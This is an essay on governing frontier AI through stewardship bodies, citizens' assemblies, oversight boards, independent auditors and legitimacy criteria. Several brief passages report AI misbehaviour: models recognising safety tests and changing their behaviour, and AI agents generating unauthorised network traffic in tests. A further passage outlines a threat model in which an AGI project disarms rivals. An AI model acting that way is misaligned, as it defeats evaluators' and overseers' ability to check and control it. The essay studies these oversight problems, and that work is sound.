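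Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports praise from Max Tegmark. He leads the Future of Life Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, so his praise is weak evidence of wider influence.

An earlier Vatican effort shows how hard such influence is to detect. In February 2020 Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised. It named facial recognition as a technology that might need new regulation. That June IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. They might have done this without the Rome Call, since Amazon, which had not signed it, suspended police use of its own system in the same week. All three companies were responding to the protests after a police officer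 murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis.

Moral authority has sometimes settled much larger matters. Argentina and Chile nearly went to war over three islands in 1978, then accepted Pope John Paul II as mediator and signed a treaty in 1984. Both countries were mostly Catholic, and both governments had reason to want a way out that did not look like surrender. AI companies might accept a mediator for the same reason if they were already looking for a way to slow down together, but a mediator has much less to offer a company that expects to beat its competitors.

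### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone further than any other large technology company in letting outsiders overrule it. Mark Zuckerberg announced the Oversight Board in 2018, when scandals over user data and misinformation had badly damaged trust in Facebook. People often call the board the company's "supreme court", according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*. Its members include academics, former politicians and journalists.

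Meta funds the Board through a trust, to keep some distance between the company and the people judging it. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, and it cannot take the money back. The trust owns a company that employs the Board's staff and pays the Board's members. The two payments together equal about half of Meta's average daily revenue. When the money runs out, Meta will decide whether to provide more.

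A case usually starts when a user disputes Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. If the user loses Meta's own appeal, they can go to the Board. The Board chooses a small number of cases, preferring those that raise a wider question. A panel of members studies each case, hears from Meta and the user, and invites public comments. The panel then drafts a decision, which a majority of the whole Board must support. Meta must carry it out within seven days unless doing so would break the law.

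The Board rules on very few of the appeals it receives. In 2021 it received more than a million and decided 20 cases. It decided 12 in 2022 and 53 in 2023, when it began issuing short decisions in cases where Meta had already admitted a mistake. Particle News' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years* reports the Board's own finding that Meta has respected its rulings. This is an achievement, because no court made Meta do it. But each ruling covers one post, or at most a group of nearly identical ones, and Meta gives up almost nothing by restoring a post.

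The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta has to answer in public but does not have to agree. The recommendations matter more than the rulings, since one change can affect billions of users, and the reported success rates look high:

| Source | Recommendations | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Board's report for 2024 | 317 | 74% | Those that Meta has carried out, is carrying out, or says it was already following |
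| Meta's figures to the end of 2025 | 326 | 80% | Those that Meta has promised to carry out, or to consider whether it can |

The Board's figures come from the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, and the 80% comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Neither percentage measures how often the Board changed what Meta does. The Board's figure counts recommendations that Meta says it was already following as successes, and Meta's figure includes recommendations it has promised to look into. Both also give a clearer definition the same weight as an overhaul of how Meta treats celebrities.

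Some recommendations clearly had an effect. In January 2023 the Board ruled that Meta should allow a common Iranian protest slogan that literally wishes death on the country's supreme leader. According to mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), Instagram posts with the phrase later rose by 29%. In February 2024 the Board criticised Meta's rule on manipulated media, which covered only certain altered videos. Two months later Meta said it would label a much wider range of AI-made content.

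The case of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, showed the Board's limits. He had threatened his opponents with violence in a Facebook video. In June 2023 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Cambodia's government banned the Board's members from the country. Meta removed the video, as required, but refused to suspend the accounts. The recommendation was not binding, and suspending a head of government could have led to Meta losing access to the whole country.

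Meta made a much bigger decision without the Board in January 2025. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct and stopped searching automatically for less serious violations. In April the Board published 11 decisions that touched on the new policies. It complained that Meta had acted hastily and had not shown that it had first examined the effects on human rights. The Board ordered Meta to remove three posts about riots in Britain and allowed two videos about transgender people to stay up, but the new policies remained in place.

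Later that year Meta asked the Board how to choose which countries to exclude if Community Notes expanded beyond the United States. The Board therefore had a say in where the policy should apply, but not in whether Meta should have adopted it.

For 2026 the Board planned to pilot reviews of Meta's decisions to suspend or restrict accounts, a common source of complaints. It had also begun early talks with other technology companies. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, calls the Board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight", which is true partly because so few other companies have tried anything similar.

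An AI company could fairly easily copy the Board to handle individual complaints, such as those from a researcher whose account it closed or a patient whose medical question its model refused to answer. It would be much harder to use such a board for decisions about releasing AI models, because users bring their cases after the harm has happened and the Board can take months to decide. For such a body to have any influence over a dangerous model, the company would have to promise to submit the model before release and wait for the decision.

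### How a citizens' assembly works

The Oversight Board's members are experts whom nobody elected. A citizens' assembly draws its authority from ordinary people instead, and a typical one works as follows:

1. The organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households.
2. From the people who accept, they draw a second lottery that matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex, region and education.
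3. The members spend several weekends learning about the question. They hear experts and campaigners on different sides, and can ask for others.
4. They discuss what they have heard in small groups, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating.
5. They draft recommendations and vote on them, often requiring a large majority.
6. The assembly sends its report to whoever convened it and disbands.

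The second lottery can correct only for characteristics that the organisers measure. If 20,000 households receive a letter and 800 people volunteer, the organisers can easily choose 100 with the right mix of ages. But people who think the exercise is a sham may never reply, so the assembly could still have too few sceptics. Organisers can reduce this problem by paying members, covering childcare and asking volunteers about their opinions beforehand.

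The convener also chooses the question, which may be the most important power. An assembly asked to advise on how a chatbot should discuss politics cannot easily decide that the company should not have built it.

Even a government that has publicly made a strong commitment to a citizens' assembly may ignore its proposals. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to put a French climate assembly's proposals forward "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and his government weakened many of the others. The members later gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because it was followed by a referendum, in which voters made the final decision instead of the politicians who had convened the assembly.

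### What AI companies have done with public input

AI companies have mostly used shorter and cheaper methods than a full assembly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked around 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The sample roughly matched the adult population on age, sex, income and region, but the organisers left out people who were unfamiliar with AI.

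Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass, as well as add statements of their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, so the researchers could pick out the statements that had support in every group and turn them into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

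About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories the researchers tested.

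The experiment showed that a company can use public opinion to shape a working model without making the model worse. Because the model was no worse, the experiment did not test whether Anthropic would accept a public decision that hurt its business. Anthropic did not switch its products to the public's constitution, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer constitution that replaced it in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

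Meta's community forums involved more discussion. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to talk about chatbots. Participants answered a survey, read briefing material, debated in small online groups and questioned experts. They then answered the survey again to show how their views had changed. Majorities thought it was acceptable for chatbots to remember earlier conversations and behave like humans, as long as users knew about it.

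These answers suited Meta, which wanted to build chatbots of this kind. Stanford's researchers helped run the process and published the results, so the favorable answers don't mean it was rigged. But the question assumed that Meta would build the chatbots. A forum whose members told Meta to drop a profitable feature would be a better test of the company's intentions.

In 2025 the Stanford lab went from working with one company to working with several, through a joint forum on AI agents whose backers included Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. A shared forum could remove some of the competitive problem, because every company would hear the same recommendations at once. But none of the companies had agreed to be bound by them.

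That year, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and kept others. This process turned public opinion into working rules more directly than Meta's forum had, but OpenAI still chose which disagreements to act on.

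### The proposed Global AI Assembly

One Project, an American non-profit, proposes a Global AI Assembly in which people chosen by lot would define safety standards and ethical limits for AI. Fairhead's *Democratic AI to serve the public* summarises the plan, which has four parts: binding rules, incentives that reward public benefit, wide sharing of the economic gains, and partial public ownership of AI companies. One Project argues that democratic oversight could free companies from a "multipolar trap", in which each puts speed and profit ahead of safety because its rivals do.

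Suppose the assembly decided that no company should release a model that can break into hospital computers until hospitals have had six months to improve their defences. A careful company would gain from the rule if its rivals followed it too. But a rival that refused would gain even more, because it would have the market to itself for six months. The rule would therefore have to be binding to work, and an assembly cannot make its own decisions binding.

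Both of One Project's precedents depend on a government that already had power and gave some of it away. German workers elect half the supervisory board of large companies because a 1976 law requires it. Parisians can vote on how to spend part of the city's investment budget because the city set the money aside. A global assembly would need many governments to give up some power at once, or the AI companies to do so by contract.

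In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials are making decisions about AI in private meetings without political accountability, and that both groups have strong incentives to go faster. She argues that whatever replaces this arrangement must be representative, transparent and accountable. This includes the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, which she considers no more democratic than the government's improvised interventions.

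Her three conditions are useful because a body can meet one and fail the others. The Oversight Board publishes its reasoning in detail, but its members do not represent Facebook's users. Meta's forums were more representative, at least of four countries, but Meta did not have to answer to their members afterwards. Ditchley drafted the Dumfries House Principles in confidential talks among people the public had not chosen. Confidentiality probably helped rival executives speak frankly, but Ditchley could still publish the main disagreements now that the talks are over.

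### Respectability or a first step towards law?

The main objection to all these bodies is that they make companies look responsible without restraining them. An executive photographed at Buckingham Palace gains some credibility even if the company changes nothing. Worse, a government that does not want to regulate can point to the voluntary effort as a reason to wait. Defenders reply that norms often come before laws. People first agree on what decent behaviour is, some companies adopt it, and legislators then find it much easier to require it of everyone. The Asilomar scientists' recommendations became government guidelines in this way.

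METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is a recent example of a body that influenced companies it had no power over. In 2023 it helped to develop the idea that AI companies should publish policies that set out which dangerous capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted such a policy that September. Sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish their own, and in 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish something similar.

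The law requires companies to follow the policies they publish but lets them decide most of the content, so the policies need not be strict. Anthropic was still able to drop a central guarantee from its policy. The law largely requires companies to describe their precautions in public, which they had already been willing to do. They had been much less willing to fix a point at which they would stop.

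Axon, an American company that sells Tasers and body cameras to police, is the clearest case of advisers changing an expensive decision. In 2019 its ethics board advised against putting facial recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed, giving up a product that many police forces would probably have bought. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it would develop the drones anyway, for use in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

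Axon's advisers had influence because the company valued their presence and they were willing to resign together, over a specific product, while the press was watching. Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI by itself, over a general lack of progress, and the companies lost very little. But Axon's restraint was temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

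The objection is therefore right about most of what these bodies have achieved so far, but the reply correctly describes how they could achieve more. A norm is most likely to become law when it is precise enough to copy into a statute and some companies already follow it. "Prudence at the frontier" is not precise enough. The people who attended the Dumfries House meeting could turn it into a testable promise, such as giving outside testers a set number of weeks with every new frontier model and publishing the testers' main findings before release. Legislators could copy that wording, and anyone could check whether a company had kept the promise.

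## How can a stewardship body be held to account?

A foundation with its own money and a board that chooses its own successors does not depend on customers, shareholders or voters, so by default it answers to nobody. Many stewardship bodies publish reports, but few have given any outsider the power to penalize them.

### Who can impose a penalty

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) uses "accountability" only for cases where someone has a recognised right to judge the powerful against a standard and punish them for missing it. This happens after the fact, and the ICANN community's right to dismiss ICANN's directors is an example. A veto, such as the one ICANN held over the Internet Society's sale of .org, instead prevents a decision from taking effect.

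People who agree that an institution needs more accountability often disagree about whom it should answer to. Some think the powerful should answer to whoever gave them their power, while others think they should answer to the people their decisions affect. Grant and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which answers to the governments that created and fund it, especially the richest ones. Many of its critics think it should answer to the poor people affected by its projects.

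An AI steward would face the same dispute, since a company's founders might create it but its decisions could affect almost everyone. Letting everyone affected take part is hard, though. If being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a say in meetings of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries.

Grant and Keohane identify seven kinds of accountability that already operate in world politics. They leave out elections because no global institution holds them. The table applies these seven kinds to four forms of stewardship body. Its entries are inferences from how each form works.

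| Kind of accountability | Foundation with an endowment | Trust that appoints directors | Certifier | Citizens' assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a superior can dismiss a subordinate | Covers staff, not the board | None over the trustees | Covers staff, not the board | None |
| Supervisory: another organisation oversees it | Usually a state attorney general | Anyone who can change or end the trust | A government, if it licenses certifiers | Whoever convened it |
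| Fiscal: funders can withhold money | Very little | Depends on who pays its costs | The companies it certifies | The convener, mostly beforehand |
| Legal: a court can enforce its duties | Yes | Yes, if someone has the right to sue | Yes, for fraud or negligence | Very little |
| Market: buyers or investors can go elsewhere | None | None | Buyers can ignore its mark | None |
| Peer: similar bodies can refuse to work with it | Some | Little | Some | Little |
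| Reputational: the public can think less of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly, since it disbands |

An endowment protects a foundation from donor pressure, but it also removes donors' power to object. A certifier has the opposite problem, since it depends on fees from the companies it judges.

All four forms depend partly on the threat of a damaged reputation, which is an unreliable penalty. In 1995 Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil installation, in the Atlantic, saying the installation held about 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later admitted that its figure was far too high, and an independent certifier broadly confirmed Shell's estimate. Greenpeace was embarrassed, but it remained one of the world's best-known campaign groups.

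Grant and Keohane think weak formal accountability matters less for an organisation that has little besides its reputation, and more as the organisation gains power. This seems a sensible rule for AI. A charity that hosts confidential talks needs little of the extensive oversight that a committee needs if it can halt the release of a model.

### Who can sue when a charity abandons its purpose

The most important penalties for a foundation come from the courts. A charity's beneficiaries may be the whole public, so English law made the attorney general responsible for enforcing charitable purposes on the public's behalf. American states adopted the same rule. A state attorney general can typically demand a charity's records and ask a court to recover misspent money, remove directors or stop a sale. In England and Wales, a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission, now does much of this work.

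A few other people can usually sue. A director or trustee who disagrees with the rest of the board can sue them, and so can someone with a special interest in the charity, such as a resident of a home that it runs. In many states, the person who set up a charitable trust can also sue to enforce it. An ordinary donor to a non-profit corporation usually cannot sue unless the terms of the gift reserved that right. A member of the public with no connection to the charity cannot sue on their own, but California and some other states let private citizens ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name.

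These limits keep charities from having to spend money defending lawsuits brought by anyone who dislikes them. But they also mean that if the attorney general does nothing, probably nobody else will act. Attorneys general have few people for this work. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott and colleagues, 2016) counted the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff in state charity offices, for a country with more than a million charities.

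Attorneys general are also politicians. In 2002 the trustees of a school for poor children in Pennsylvania decided to sell their controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company and put the money into a wider range of investments. The state's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale temporarily because it might harm the town of Hershey, and the trustees abandoned it. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimated that blocking the sale cost the school's trust about $850 million. The case showed that the state could overrule trustees who controlled a large company, but the intervention mainly benefited local voters rather than the children.

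A purpose trust like Anthropic's is usually outside this system unless its purpose is legally charitable. Only those whom the law or the trust's terms allow to sue can then enforce it. In Anthropic's case, these are the company and groups of large shareholders. The founders of a new trust could name an outside enforcer, such as a university or a consumer group, and set aside money for its legal costs, though they would risk the enforcer suing for reasons of its own.

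### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for everyday problems. The most common of these is probably capture by whoever pays. Some of the best evidence on preventing capture comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

A 1996 court order required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat, India, to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not doing the work.

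Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose the other 233 for new ones, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

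1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

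Near the end of the study, the researchers also rechecked some plants that were still under the old rules. Their auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the researchers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

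The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully where the new ones applied, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

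This result is less secure than the one about honesty. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were real.

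The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as accuracy began to affect their pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus.

Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, the regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for a court to agree. Since then software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee, but by 2019 the regulator had not introduced independent rechecks on site. The experiment cannot show how well random assignment works without anyone checking the auditors. Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered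 versions of the scheme but did not change their rules.

### What the experiment means for AI evaluators

Under the White House pact of September 2026, each AI company is to hire its own auditor, as under Gujarat's old system. The Gujarat experiment is a strong reason to have someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies pay their evaluators through a pooled fund run by an independent body. No contributor could supply more than 20% of that body's own budget, so it would need at least five contributors. The three companies planning the Standards Authority could not meet this rule alone. Companies could also leave the fund when they disliked a finding, unless fees were compulsory. The Gujarat experiment did not test for this problem, because the researchers had raised the money themselves.

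Random assignment would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained to take the same measurements. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model well, and each new evaluator would need access to a company's secrets and time to learn its systems.

Rechecking would also reveal less about AI than it did in Gujarat, where a second team could put its instruments in the same chimney and find out whether the first team had told the truth. A second AI evaluator could repeat a random sample of tests and catch invented or careless results, but if the tests fail to detect a dangerous ability, both evaluators will miss it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites evidence that frontier models can recognise safety tests with an accuracy approaching 80% and change their behaviour.

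Finally, Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. An AI company could still release a model after an honest but alarming audit report unless someone else had the power to stop it.

### Boards, information and purpose

A board that picks its own successors tends to choose people its members already know and agree with, even if the overseer is paid differently. Founders can let outsiders, such as a group of universities or several governments, fill some of the seats, but those outsiders may choose political allies or people who know little about AI.

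Limited terms make it easier to correct a bad appointment, but they also remove people who have just learned the job. Very short renewable terms can make members less independent, because they must keep pleasing whoever reappoints them. In the body that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. This protects members from angry companies, but it leaves the body to police itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't say who would appoint the members.

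Even an independent board will depend on the company it oversees for much of its information. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with many technical experts, can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. A contract could guarantee access and require the overseer to publish every refusal by the company. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access equal to that of its employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

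Greater access makes leaks more likely, and evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may start to think like them or hope for a job there. A ban on joining the company for a year or two would reduce this second risk but make evaluators harder to recruit. Access also doesn't guarantee understanding. In May 2026 OpenAI's own engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in tests, but they did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July.

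A body can also drift from its purpose as its founders leave. The usual remedy is a precise purpose that an outsider can enforce in court, but a precise purpose can become obsolete. The March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio, then turned to birth defects once vaccines had made polio rare in America. A strict enforcer might have objected to this sensible change.

An expiry date deals with obsolescence better, since the body closes unless someone decides it is still useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues would dissolve their proposed body after two years if no AI company or investment fund had taken part. An expiry date is riskier for a body with real power over companies, because they could delay until it closed or lobby against its renewal.

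### Powers that nobody uses

An overseer with strong powers may hesitate to use them. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones. The bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023, and FINMA said afterwards that it needed more powers.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an evaluator's concern go first to a named manager, then to the company's board, and then to the independent body, with a deadline for each step. The evaluators could also order a halt to actions listed in advance, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. They would have to record any decision not to act so that others could review it.

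The threshold for intervening is hard to set, because the overseer will interrupt harmless work if it is too low and miss real dangers if it is too high. Rewarding an overseer for the number of halts it orders would be a mistake, because a company that fixes problems early needs fewer halts. A rehearsal is an easier way to test whether a power works. For example, OpenAI's safety committee could order a practice halt of a minor update and measure how long the company took to comply.

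### Three questions and four tests

*Who Can Say No?* came out in October 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had said that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rikard Rosenbacke, an independent researcher in Sweden, wrote it with two colleagues at Lund University and Martin McKee of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

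1. Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who is responsible for approving it?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI systems build new AI faster than people can check it?

The paper sets four tests for an answer, to stop organisations from replying with vague statements of support. An answer must name a person with the authority to decide and give the date when the arrangement took effect or will take effect. It must include a number that outsiders can verify, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that there has been none. On the third question, the paper asks companies to publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to review it.

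The tests also work for stewardship bodies. The table applies them to five, using what is publicly known.

| Body | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Partly: Zico Kolter chairs the committee that can halt a release | October 2025 | No public count of releases challenged or changed | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No: the trustees are known, but none can stop a release | First reached a board majority in April 2026 | No public count of decisions challenged or changed | It has no direct stop |
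| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | No: its posts are unfilled | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | None yet | Undecided |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No: it does not reveal who sat on each panel | Has taken cases since October 2020 | 53 cases decided in 2023 | Yes, for individual posts |
| ICANN, on the sale of .org | Partly: the whole board decided | 30 April 2020 | One sale refused | Yes |

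ICANN comes closest to passing, but the two bodies with rights over frontier AI companies do much worse. The OpenAI Foundation could improve its result within a week by publishing how many releases its committee has questioned and whether it has ever halted one.

None of the five fully passes the first test, because all of them decide as groups. This may be a fault in the test, since founders often choose a committee so that no one person has the final say. Publishing each member's vote and reasons would give outsiders specific people to question without ending group decisions.

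The tests show whether outsiders can check a claim, not whether the body does its job well. A powerless committee could pass the last test by admitting that it had never stopped anything. The paper acknowledges this and rates an honest admission above a description of a process.

They also argue that companies have a commercial reason to answer, because a hospital or bank could more easily defend buying from a company that did. This would help only if customers asked. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if more organisations had to keep such records.

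### Rating whole systems of oversight

*Who Can Say No?* tests one organisation's answers at a time, whereas Rost's April 2026 paper compares whole systems of oversight using six requirements from political theory. The rules must be justifiable to the people they bind, and overseers must be able to demand explanations and impose consequences. Someone must be able to correct or halt the AI system. People affected must be able to contest decisions, authority must sit at a suitable level of government, and the system must keep working when part of it fails. For each requirement, Rost asks one question and uses written criteria to give a rating of strong, adequate, strained or failing.

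| System of oversight | Consequences and explanations | Power to correct or halt | Requirements rated strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | Strong | Strong | 1 |
| International nuclear inspections, as a model for AI | Strong | Strained | 2 |
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Adequate | 3 |
| The EU's AI Act | Strained | Adequate | 3 |
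| Britain's AI Security Institute | Adequate | Failing | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Strained | 6 |

Rost suspects that oversight gets harder as AI systems become more capable than the people checking them. The ratings fit this idea, but they could equally reflect differences between the overseers. The most capable models have the newest and weakest overseers, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has had more than a century of practice. Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot separate the two explanations.

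Rost, who runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI, chose all the ratings alone, and some are debatable. Rost rates the voluntary commitments above the British institute on the power to correct or halt a model, because companies can correct their own models. But the British institute tests models from some of the same companies, which can correct those models just as easily. A second rater might well have scored the two equally. None of the six systems is a foundation or trust, so the ratings provide little direct evidence about stewardship bodies.

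The British institute publishes a lot about the models it tests but cannot make a company change them, whereas the FDA can have a device withdrawn. Withdrawing a product takes less technical understanding than proving it safe. For example, a steward could have the right to pause a model whenever the developer missed an agreed testing deadline, and its members would not need to understand the model to see that the deadline had passed.

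## Who should hold power over a transformative technology?

A body can explain its decisions and accept penalties yet still have no right to its power. Four candidates for holding power over AI have serious defenders: elected governments, companies and their investors, non-state stewards, and a mixture of these with no one in overall control. Elected governments have the best claim to make rules that bind everyone, though that claim is weaker beyond their borders. Stewards have a good claim to test, advise and experiment, but a poor claim to rule alone. A mixture protects people from abuse by any single power-holder but may be unable to stop a race to develop AI.

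### Authorisation and results

People judge a claim to power mainly by whether those affected authorised it, usually through a vote, and by whether it produces good results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called the first input legitimacy and the second output legitimacy.

Suppose a foundation halts a model that most people wanted, and tests later show it would have helped terrorists make a virus. The foundation was right, judged by results. But if we ask whether it was authorised to make the decision, the good outcome was luck, because nobody had given the foundation that job and nobody could have overruled it if it had been wrong.

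Neither test is easy to apply to AI. AI affects almost everyone alive and many people not yet born, and no election includes all of them. The results usually become clear only afterwards, and people disagree about which are good. A patient may welcome a cheaper drug from the same AI system that put a neighbour out of work.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane combined the two tests for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They thought the consent of states was too weak a standard, because many governments do not represent their people. Global democracy was too strong a standard, because the world has nothing like a single electorate. They proposed these criteria instead:

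1. Democratic states consent to the institution and go on consenting.
2. It does not persistently violate the most basic human rights.
3. It provides benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative.
4. Its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.
5. Outsiders can get the information they need to check all this and to challenge the institution's goals.

Buchanan and Keohane treated the requirements about rights, benefits and conduct as matters of degree, so an institution that meets more of them has a stronger claim. The benefit criterion compares an institution with the available alternatives, which helps imperfect ones. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might do well on it, because no other body sets common safety tests for those companies. But it would fail the consent criterion, because no government has agreed to it.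 The OpenAI Foundation does slightly better on consent, since two American states negotiated its terms, but no other country had a say.

Some scholars use "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that power over them is rightful, whether or not it is. Abiri (2026) uses the word this way in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* and argues that good performance does not create this belief. Social media, for example, made it far easier to speak and organise, yet the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri wants the important rules for AI to come from institutions that people already recognise, with reasons they can follow and an impartial review for anyone who objects.

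Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's moderation decisions and gives reasons for its rulings. But Abiri argues that such court-like procedures can justify only how Meta moderates speech, not its having so much power over speech in the first place. Likewise, people can still ask why a foundation should appoint an AI company's directors, however careful its procedures are.

### Elected governments

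An elected government has a claim to this power because everyone under its laws, apart from children and most foreigners, can vote to remove the people who made those laws. It can also compel a company that refuses to cooperate, which is why most of the stewards that succeeded with earlier technologies had government backing.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds an argument specific to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its argument runs as follows:

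1. The first project to build AGI will decide whose instructions the system follows.
2. AGI may speed up AI research so much that far more capable systems soon follow.
3. The project could then be strong enough to disarm other powers and stop them from catching up.
4. Whoever governs the project would, in effect, govern the world.

If that is a real possibility, Forethought thinks governments should lead the project. Nobody designed corporate boards to hold political power. A chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it, and even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would be in charge. Forethought also expects a government to take over a successful private project anyway, probably in a hurry and without involving its allies.

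Forethought would prefer a group of democracies to a single one, so that the others could resist if one turned authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The members would renegotiate the whole arrangement after a set number of years. Forethought holds these views weakly, and says only that the risk of a world government makes this design more desirable than it would otherwise be.

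The danger of government control is that it would concentrate power in states that already have armies and police. Forethought's own reasoning supports this worry, since it considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government because the company's own government could watch it and step in. No one within the country could do the same to a government project. Adding more governments creates checks inside the project but leaves fewer rivals outside it.

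Most of humanity would also have no vote. Forethought replies that the largest gain comes from avoiding rule by one person. Replacing one ruler with a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, and then including everyone on Earth multiplies it by less than 100. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

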